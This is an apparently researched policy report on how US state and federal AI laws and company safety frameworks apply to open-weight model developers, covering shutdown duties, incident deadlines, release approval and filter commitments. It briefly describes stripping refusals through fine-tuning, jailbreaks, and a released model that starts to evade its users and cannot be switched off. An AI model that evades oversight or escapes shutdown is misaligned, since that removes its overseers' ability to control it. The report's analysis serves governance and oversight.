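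The omission probably makes little difference to what a developer can write. The state's reporting form must cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer can still add that it does not know who modified the copy or how, but the developer has less protection if the regulator thinks the report has too little detail. The regulator could restore the clause by rule, because the law gives it broad rulemaking power.

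The scope also becomes slightly less clear. The memorandum referred to an incident report, "if any", on a modified model, which left open whether a developer would always have to file one. A court might consult the memorandum on this point, but the memorandum is not part of the law.

The law firm Burgher Gray (2026) argued in January that the memorandum did not solve the more basic problem of diagnosing an incident within 72 hours. A developer may have to risk getting the facts wrong to avoid missing the deadline. The right to file an amended report helps, but the final law does not expressly protect good-faith incident reports that later need correction.

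### Deadlines for the hypothetical release

California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had originally proposed California's approach, with 15 days to report and no duty until an incident had definitely happened, but legislators secured the stricter rule.

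The table assumes that the death qualifies as a critical safety incident and that the developer first learns of it at noon on 1 June 2027.

| State | Situation | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | 16 June |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Noon on 2 June |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Noon on 4 June |
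| New York | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Noon on 2 June |

If the developer had received convincing evidence at noon on 28 May but had not confirmed it until 1 June, New York's ordinary deadline would have passed at noon on 31 May. This rule is harder for open-weight developers to meet because they have no logs of released copies to check during the three days.

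A past death does not by itself create an imminent risk, but a modified copy does if it is still running and could kill again. An open-weight developer usually cannot stop that copy, so it is more likely than a developer that hosts its model to face the 24-hour deadline for alerting the police or another suitable authority. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that in New York this alert does not replace the 72-hour report to the regulator.

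California may shorten its reporting period to 48 hours for most incidents under a framework Newsom proposed in November 2026, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). In the hypothetical, that would move the deadline from 16 June to 3 June. The proposal also includes emergency shutdown powers, but it is not law.

Unlike the EU Code, neither state's law directly requires developers to search for incidents. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents and then follow that description. An open-weight developer that promised only to read messages from the public might comply and still miss most incidents involving released copies of its model. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to either state, which may reveal some of those the developer misses.

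### The duties sorted

"Large" marks duties that apply only to large frontier developers.

| Duty | State | Developers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | Both | Large | Release-time |
| Comply with the framework | Both | Large | Depends on its promises; control-dependent if they include monitoring or rolling back every copy |
| Review the framework yearly and publish material changes | Both | Large | Continuing information |
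| Publish a transparency report | Both | All, with more detail from large | Release-time, and again for each substantially modified version the developer deploys |
| Protect unreleased weights as the framework describes | Both | Large | Release-time for published weights |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Both | Large | Continuing information |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Both | All | Continuing information |
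| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | California | All | Continuing information |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | New York | All | Continuing information |
| Alert an authority to imminent danger within 24 hours | Both | All | Continuing information |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | All; internal reporting channel for large | Continuing information |
| File and renew a disclosure statement and pay fees | New York | Large | Release-time, then continuing information |

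## Shutdown, licence revocation and release approval in US bills

Several US bills go further than the laws enacted in California and New York, and deal directly with stopping a model or keeping it off the market. A developer that plans to publish its weights can comply with a rule requiring approval before release as fully as any other developer, because it still holds every copy at that point. But a rule requiring it to always be able to shut the model down could prevent it from ever publishing the weights. Most of these bills have not passed. California's legislators narrowed their shutdown clause before passing it, and New York's legislators passed a ban on dangerous releases but later removed it.

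### What SB 1047 meant by a full shutdown

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a phrase whose meaning changed as the bill moved through the legislature.

The bill as introduced defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including all copies and derivative models, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". If "a person" meant the developer, the definition covered only computers the developer owned or rented. If it meant anyone, the developer needed a way to stop copies on other people's computers, and no developer that had published the weights could have complied.

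The shutdown duty applied from before training began, but only until the developer made a "positive safety determination", which the spring 2024 amendments in California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for changes that people might make after training. A developer that qualified could publish the weights without keeping any means of shutdown. The bill's supporters relied on this exemption in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, which told developers that they could open-source any covered model once they had tested it and reasonably found no such capability.

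In mid-2024 an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, according to its analysis (California State Assembly, *SB 1047*). Without the exemption, the shutdown duty would have applied to every covered model, however harmless, and the old definition would have become a much bigger problem for open-weight developers.

The final text solved this problem by redefining a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. A developer that published its weights and hosted nothing would therefore have had no running copy to shut down, and one that also ran a hosted version would have needed an off switch only for that version. The definition is less clear about a copy that a cloud company runs under contract with the developer, since the contract may give the developer a right to stop it.

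The final version of SB 1047 limited incident reports in the same way. According to the California Legislature's summary, a developer would have had to report safety incidents affecting the model or any derivative "controlled by the developer". The bill would therefore probably not have required a report of the death in the hypothetical release. California's enacted law might, because its reporting requirement does not depend on who controls the copy.

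SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model. An operator can do this whether or not the customer started from published weights. But the duty would have affected few people who modify open models, because fine-tuning usually needs far less computing power than the bill's threshold for training.

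### Bars on releasing a dangerous model

Even with the narrower shutdown clause, SB 1047 prohibited developers, including open-weight developers, from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The law firm Pillsbury describes this provision as an explicit ban on deployment. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

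This was a release-time duty, since a developer could comply by keeping the weights private. Unlike the shutdown clause, it covered derivatives that the developer did not control. The developer's written safety protocol also had to address possible dangerous modifications to the model after training. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the person who fine-tuned it spent more than $10 million on computing and used more than 3 x 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. Before publishing the weights, the original developer would therefore have had to assess what the model could do without its safeguards.

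The original version of New York's RAISE Act similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. "Deploy" included making the model available for others to modify and copy. Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but the March 2026 rewrite left this ban out.

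Under either standard, a developer could be allowed to host a model but not to publish its weights. Suppose a model can give expert help with a nerve agent, but filters on the developer's servers block nearly every such request. The risk from the hosted service might be reasonable. A regulator deciding whether publishing the weights posed an unreasonable risk could fairly consider both that the filters would be lost and that the release would be permanent.

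The RAISE bar might also have applied after release. A developer that learned its weights were dangerous but left them on its download page would arguably still have been making the model available. It could have complied by deleting its files. The bar concerned what the developer did, so other people's continued use of old copies would not in itself have been a new violation.

Both prohibitions depended on the word "unreasonable", which neither bill defined by a test result or a number. Open-weight developers therefore could not be certain that publication was lawful, but they could argue from evidence that it was, for example that fine-tuning could not restore a dangerous ability they had removed by filtering the training data.

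### Revoking a licence instead of access

California's AI Transparency Act deals with identifying AI-made content, not with catastrophic risk. It applies to generators of images, video and audio that have more than a million monthly users, and requires their providers to put a hidden disclosure in the content. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add this disclosure. As Newsom signed it in 2024, the Act requires the provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has removed that ability. The licensee must then stop using the system.

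The duty to revoke licences does not require a developer to keep control of its weights. A developer that has published its weights can revoke a licence by sending a notice, without accessing anyone's copy, and it has to act only against licensees it knows about. If it discovered at noon on 1 June 2027 that a licensee had removed the disclosures, it would have until noon on 5 June to send the notice.

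The Act does require a licence that the developer can end. Microsoft's image generator Mage-Flow came with the MIT licence, which has no clause allowing the developer to terminate it. The Apache 2.0 licence, also common for open models, expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable. If a model with either licence fell under the Act, its developer might be unable to end the licence as required, because of the terms it chose at release. A developer could avoid this by writing a licence that ends automatically when a user removes the disclosures, but the model would then no longer be open source in the usual sense.

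Revocation would also do little to stop a user who ignores it. The company in the example would still have a working copy, and the provider or the state would have to go to court to make it stop. Legislators addressed part of this gap in 2025 with AB 853. From January 2027, sites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the disclosures, and they can comply by deleting the files.

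### The kill switch bills

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would also allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

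A second page from Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, lists the required capabilities in more detail, including stopping a model's operations, ending users' access and suspending accounts or uses that the company considers risky. A developer has these powers over copies it hosts but not over copies it has released.

If the bill covers released copies, it would be harder on open-weight developers than anything in the EU Code of Practice. Measure 4.2 of the Code causes them difficulty only if a published model proves unacceptably dangerous. A duty to maintain the ability to shut a model down applies all the time, so a developer would breach it on the day it published the weights, even if nobody misused the model. If the bill covers only systems that the company operates, a developer could publish weights and comply by keeping an off switch on its own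 service, as under the final SB 1047. The bill's sponsors could settle this by adding the phrase "controlled by the developer", which California's legislators used.

The bill's penalties would run up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for failing to obey an emergency shutdown order. If the bill became law before the hypothetical release and covered released copies, the developer could owe as much as $184 million for lacking the shutdown capability by 1 June 2027, 92 days after publishing its weights. If the department then ordered a shutdown, 30 days of failing to achieve one could cost another $600 million, equal to the company's annual revenue.

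But the hypothetical developer might not be covered. The bill would generally apply to systems that used more than $100 million of computing power and to companies earning at least $500 million a year "from those systems", whereas California and New York count a large frontier developer's total revenue. Companies that publish weights may earn little from the model, because anyone can run it without paying them. The bill's revenue threshold could therefore exempt some open-weight developers from the shutdown duty, even if their models are very capable and state law treats the developers as large.

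Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that it joined Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and Senator Josh Hawley's safety bill, and that none of the three had a timetable for a vote. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a federal programme to test advanced systems. A developer can submit to testing before it publishes anything, so that part of the 2025 bill is a release-time duty.

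### New state proposals

Most state bills since the SB 1047 veto have avoided shutdown duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared California's SB 53, the original RAISE bill and a Michigan bill, and found that state legislators had shifted from liability towards transparency. All three would have required large developers to publish safety protocols, a duty that applies at release. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes it as similar to the California and New York laws.

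California is returning to stronger measures. On 7 December 2026, state senators introduced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package followed Newsom's November framework.

A developer can write a shutdown plan before release, but if the state required the plan to stop every copy, an open-weight developer could not honestly write one. The moratorium on self-improving AI is easier to classify because it restricts the developer's own research. A company that had published its weights could stop its own research, though it couldn't stop others from using the weights for theirs.

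Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises California's November recommendations and similar federal proposals for not specifying what evidence would trigger a shutdown, and asks whether anyone has tested the procedure. A company with a hosted service can hold a drill and measure how long a shutdown takes. An open-weight developer can do the same on its own service, but a regulator would learn nothing from the drill about released copies.

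### Approval before release in the three main federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three comprehensive proposals to consider, each at a different stage:

- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and have not yet introduced it.
- Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.
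- Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Representative Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval, because it would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The FRONTIER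 Act would set no binding federal standards and, like the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations to assess models.

For an open-weight developer, these duties apply at release. The developer can give evaluators access to the model, wait for a decision and publish the weights only if the government permits it. Approval may take longer, or require stronger evidence, if the developer plans to publish the weights. A regulator could also approve a model for hosted use alone, and the developer could comply by not publishing the weights.

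The government was already using a form of approval in 2026. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as effectively formalising this practice. An open-weight developer could also start with a hosted preview for selected partners.

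Approval would matter more for open weights than for a hosted model, because it may be the government's last chance to prevent misuse. The SAFE AI Act's timetable is poorly suited to this. Hashim and colleagues report that emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin around July 2028, so the hypothetical developer could publish its weights on 1 March 2027 without the new evaluations. The government could order a halt on 1 June, but the order could not reach the copy involved in the death.

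A separate group of senators was negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court, and require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer that publishes its model weights could comply with both provisions before release. The negotiators had not published a text. Their plan would override state AI laws, whereas the three main proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

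### Halting orders after release

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as authority "to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. As with a recall under the EU's Article 93, this could mean stopping every copy of a model or only ending the developer's own supply and use of it. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the summary by Hashim and colleagues specifies which copies an order would cover, so the duty is best treated as unsettled.

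The July version of the FRONTIER Act looks easier to comply with. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer's own training or deployment. An open-weight developer could comply by no longer training new versions or distributing old ones, even if other people kept using their copies.

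To stop those people, the government would need power over users, cloud companies or download sites as well as developers.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models, limit how fast a company's models grow in capability or the resources the company puts into developing them, and require the company to maintain meaningful human oversight. These duties concern work inside the company, so a developer could still perform them after publishing an earlier model's weights. But the published weights could help another company advance faster, and the first developer could not prevent that.

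### Liability for modified versions

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. An open-weight developer could pay court-ordered compensation without access to released copies of its model, but it might face further claims over the same fault because it cannot correct those copies.

The size of this burden would depend on who is responsible for a modified copy. If someone fine-tunes a published model to break into computers and it attacks a hospital, the user intended the attack but the developer did not. A court would have to decide whether the action was "unintended" and whether the altered model was still the developer's. These questions would matter less if an unmodified model attacked the hospital without being instructed to, because the developer would then be responsible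 for the behaviour as well as the release.

A dividing line like SB 1047's would leave the original developer responsible for most altered copies, and under the European Commission's computing test, someone who modifies a model would rarely count as a provider. A rule based on who caused the harmful change would protect developers better, but a victim could have no one to sue if that person was anonymous.

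The July FRONTIER Act would have required regulators to define a "substantial modification" to a model, which could determine when a new version needs a fresh assessment. A developer can arrange assessments of its own versions but not of every version other people make, so a definition that covered those too would turn a pre-release duty into one that requires developers to keep control of the weights.

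An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, broadened what counts as catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. A series of smaller accidents involving different downloaded copies could therefore add up to a catastrophe. The developer could report the accidents it knew about, but it would struggle to tell when the total was large enough to count as one.

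### The provisions sorted

| Bill | Provision | Status | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, introduced text | Be able to shut down the model and all copies | Replaced before passage | Unsettled; control-dependent if it covered other people's computers |
| SB 1047, final text | Be able to shut down training and models the developer controls | Vetoed September 2024 | Hosted copies and training only |
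| SB 1047, final text | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 | Release-time |
| RAISE Act, original text | Do not deploy a model if this creates an unreasonable risk | Signed December 2025; removed March 2026 | Release-time, and possibly again while the developer supplies the model |
| AI Transparency Act | Revoke the licence of a user who removes disclosures | Signed 2024 | Not control-dependent; needs a licence the developer can end |
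| AI Kill Switch Act | Maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down | Introduced July 2026 | Control-dependent if it covers released copies; otherwise hosted copies only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Obey an emergency shutdown order | Introduced July 2026 | Control-dependent if it covers released copies; otherwise hosted copies only |
| California Senate package | Have an emergency shutdown plan | Introduced December 2026 | Release-time, unless the plan must stop every copy |
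| SAFE AI Act | Pass testing and meet federal standards before deployment | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Release-time |
| SAFE AI Act | Obey an emergency halting order | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Unsettled; control-dependent if every copy must stop |
| SAFE AI Act | Keep within limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Not control-dependent; covers the developer's own work |
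| SAFE AI Act | Compensate third parties for unintended actions | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Not control-dependent, but costs may be higher for released copies |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | Introduced December 2026 | Release-time |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obey an emergency order on training or deployment | Pending in committee | Not control-dependent if it covers only the developer's own activities |
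| FRONTIER Act, revised text | Undergo evaluation and obey a decision to block release | Proposed by Trahan | Release-time |

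## Sorting the commitments in developers' safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, leading AI companies mainly commit to testing models, deciding whether to release them and reporting on their risks. A company can do all of this without controlling the weights after release. The exceptions are commitments to safeguards that operate while people use a model, such as filtering requests or closing accounts. Most of these cover only the company's own service. However, Anthropic's commitment to keep filters on some models is not limited to its own service, so Anthropic could not fully keep it if it published those models' weights.

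### The current frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), while Meta at first set itself apart by publishing its Llama models. The difference shows in the latest versions of their frameworks:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has no separate rule for published weights.
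- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI showed how it adapts the framework to published weights when it released gpt-oss that August.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It allows an exception to its security requirements for open releases.
- Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, dates from 7 April 2026. It has separate testing rules for open releases.

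Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document for legal compliance. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies relevant parts of its approach to California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a similar division, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other rules and a Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary. SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, so breaking a promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy probably doesn't carry the same penalty.

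### Testing and reporting

Some commitments apply when a developer releases a model. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first offering it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version that is materially more capable if the increase could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI planned to publish two reports with each new model, one on its capabilities and one on its safeguards and how well they work.

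Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, which is a continuing information duty. It can drop a hosted model from these reports after retiring it. If it had published the model's weights, others could still be running the model after Anthropic stopped offering it, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the model was still "publicly deployed". The policy does not cover this case, presumably because it has not come up.

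Meta rates a model's risk separately for each way it might release the model. The cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge. If it solves fewer than 75 percent of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower". Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and does not proceed with that kind of release until the model has taken harder tests, such as attacking a network of several defended machines.

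For an open release, Meta also has to measure what the model can do after fine-tuning, so a model that passes as a hosted service could still fail as an open release. This is a release-time duty, because Meta can do the testing before it publishes the model, but it is more demanding than testing the model as shipped.

Three of the companies consider what other developers have released. Google DeepMind considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not increase. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

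Developers can use this reasoning for longer when the earlier model has open weights. They can no longer cite a rival's hosted model as justification once the rival withdraws it, but a downloadable model stays available, so every later developer can point to it. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

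### Protecting the weights

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2, plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

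Google can accept less security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This makes security a release-time duty for weights that Google publishes. The exception covers only security, so before any external release Google must still judge that its other safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If the model was dangerous enough to need those safeguards, Google would have to show that enough protection remained once anyone could modify the weights.

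Meta's security commitment is less clear about publication. For a model it rates high-risk, Meta promises heightened access controls to prevent theft of the weights or tampering with them. It may then release the model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Because Meta counts publishing the weights as a form of release, the access controls must end at publication, although Meta does not state this for high-risk models. For moderate-risk models, Meta says security will depend on how it plans to release them.

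If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include controls against theft of the weights. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic's main concern at this level of capability is that many people will gain access to a model without safeguards, and it thinks a widely usable jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. Publishing the weights would give people that access directly, so a security duty that ended at publication would not address this concern.

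### Monitoring users and closing accounts

ASL-3 also includes classifier guards, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it will keep these guards at least as robust as the first ones it introduced, with exemptions for trusted users, and it does not limit the commitment to its own service. If Anthropic published an ASL-3 model's weights, people could run the model without the guards, so the commitment is control-dependent for released copies.

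Anthropic has some room to change this commitment. Under the policy, "specifics may change" if the replacement measures are at least as robust, but no published safeguard is likely to match a filter that users cannot switch off. Anthropic can also depart from the practices described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports the change, and it can amend the whole policy. The commitment would therefore require Anthropic to explain an open release beforehand, but would not permanently forbid one.

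Google DeepMind avoids this problem through its wording. It lists monitoring, account moderation, user verification and patching of jailbreaks among measures that its safeguards "may include". None of these is compulsory, because the actual requirement is to bring the risk to an acceptable level. A publisher can use other measures on the list, such as safety training and rewards for people who find faults.

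Meta promises to watch for malicious hacking "across our products", which limits the commitment to hosted copies. It also promises to keep monitoring how well its safeguards against chemical and biological risks work after deployment, without mentioning products. This second promise is a continuing information duty, which Meta could still meet for a downloadable model by testing its own copy against newly discovered jailbreaks and studying modified versions that people post.

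Two other passages in Meta's framework are harder to sort. Meta requires safeguards "throughout the model lifecycle" once a model reaches one of the framework's operational thresholds, but people who download the model can remove them. Under the framework, modified versions also remain subject to "at least equivalent" safeguards if the changes are minor. This probably refers to Meta's own modifications, since the same passage covers when Meta must write a new report. If it applied to everyone's modifications, the commitment would be control-dependent, so a clearer version would specify whose changes it covers.

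Companies carry out most account bans under their ordinary terms of service. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) says its safety teams monitor usage and model behaviour in production, act against violations and pass what they learn to its upstream safety team. Anthropic can warn users, suspend them or end their access. Between July and December 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,700 of them. These practices cover only hosted copies of a model.

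The difference in wording would matter to the hypothetical developer. Suppose it had copied Anthropic's commitment on filters into its own framework, and its model could help people make biological weapons. It would have broken the commitment when it published the weights on 1 March 2027, even if nobody had yet misused them. If it had instead used Meta's phrase "across our products", it could have published the weights and still met the commitment by continuing to filter requests on its hosted version.

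### Responding to incidents and withdrawing models

Meta runs an incident response programme that looks for incidents in internal and external sources. It publishes a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, giving its tests, safeguards and reasons for the release decision. It promises to update the report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident. The hypothetical developer could do the same after the death it discovers on 1 June. It might know less than a company with logs, but neither commitment requires logs.

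Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessments and safeguards based on what it learns after release. It aims to give governments relevant information if a model poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating, mitigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. An open-weight developer can investigate and report incidents, but it can mitigate them only if corrections and warnings are enough, as is also true under the EU Code.

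Of the powers a developer might use, withdrawing a model most clearly requires control of its weights, but these frameworks hardly mention it. Anthropic commits to delaying the development and release of what it calls "highly capable" models in two situations. If it has a clear lead over competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors have stronger protections, it will wait until it matches them. It does not commit to withdrawing a model already in use. Meta and Google DeepMind likewise decide before release whether a model's risk is acceptable. These companies could still withdraw a hosted model, so the lack of a commitment is weak evidence of what they would do in an emergency.

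Open-weight developers can more easily follow a framework that does not commit them to withdrawing models than the EU Code, whose Measure 4.2 can require them to recall one.

### Meta's rules for an open release

Meta, whose framework permits open releases, asks staff to consider a different attacker for each kind of access. For a closed model, the attacker tries to jailbreak the model by sending requests through Meta's interface. For an open-weight model, or a hosted one that customers can fine-tune, the attacker can also train the model further to change its behaviour. Safeguards have to withstand whichever attacker is realistic.

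This makes it hard for Meta to publish a model that it rates high-risk. For biological risks, Meta says it might, for example, accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time on a refusal test, and at least 40 percent of the time under a range of attacks. A model could reach those scores and still lose its refusals through fine-tuning, so if Meta applied its own rule about attackers, passing the test would not be enough for an open release.

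Meta's latest revision changed more for closed models than for open ones. Under the first version, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model rated high-risk. It may now release one if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. For a model kept on Meta's own servers, those safeguards could include filters, rate limits and identity checks. If Meta publishes the weights, it has to rely on safeguards that still work after further training by others, and it may have none that are good enough.

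Meta also updates a model's preparedness report if it moves the model from a closed deployment to an open release. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 and planned to release those of a version of the more advanced Muse Spark within weeks. Muse Spark already existed as a closed model, so under this rule Meta could not simply reuse its assessment of the closed deployment.

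Verdict reported that Meta had evaluated Muse Glimmer under its framework and assessed it for open-weight release in every relevant category. Meta trained Glimmer partly on the outputs of Muse Spark. Assessing the smaller model therefore required checking which of Spark's dangerous abilities it had picked up, as well as what it had learned from its other training data.

### How OpenAI applied its framework to gpt-oss

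OpenAI had to adapt its Preparedness Framework before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI releases it.

According to its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI first tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as it would ship. It then fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to show what a skilled, well-funded group of attackers could do with the weights. It did not do this kind of fine-tuning for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities available from open models. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned version stayed below the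 High level.

OpenAI's case left out the filters, abuse monitoring and bans that protect its own services, because they would not cover released copies. According to the model card, developers might need to add their own safeguards to reproduce those in OpenAI's products.

Every step OpenAI took to justify the release was a release-time duty. Afterwards, it mostly kept a way to receive information, through its form for reporting harmful output. So a developer can apply a framework designed for hosted models to published weights, as long as the model is weak enough not to need hosted safeguards.

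If gpt-oss had reached the High level after fine-tuning, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that still worked when an attacker had the weights, or a reason to think the extra danger was small because similar models were already available. If it had neither, it could have complied with the framework only by keeping the weights private. Because gpt-oss stayed below the threshold, the release does not show what OpenAI would have decided.

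### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026, starts from the problem OpenAI faced with gpt-oss. It accompanies Framework 2.0, a general framework for advanced AI by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the procedures in Framework 2.0 assume that a developer can control access, monitor use and roll back a release. Tse and colleagues go through its six stages, identify the procedures that fail without those powers and propose replacements. They cover only models whose dangerous capabilities are near the frontier, because they want to spare developers of other open models the extra work.

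**Risk identification.** The main added risks come from other people changing the model. One skilled person may remove its safeguards and share the result with many unskilled users. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident. If many products use the same model, its flaws remain in each product until the company behind it installs a fix.

Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Meta similarly thinks loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment. Even if so, it would not necessarily be equally easy to stop. A developer can switch off a hosted model that starts to evade its users, but to stop a released copy, it must find whoever is running it and hope they can switch it off.

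**Risk thresholds.** Framework 2.0 lets a hosted model's safeguards offset some of the danger from its capabilities. Under the open-weight version, developers instead weigh four factors together, without a formula: what a well-resourced user could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, who might misuse the model, where people might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same capability can cross the threshold in one society but not in another.

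That last idea is hard to apply to open weights. A company can limit a hosted service to countries with good defences, but it cannot stop released weights from reaching other countries. A developer that applied the idea would have to set its threshold for the least prepared society its model might reach. Tse and colleagues do not explain how to do that.

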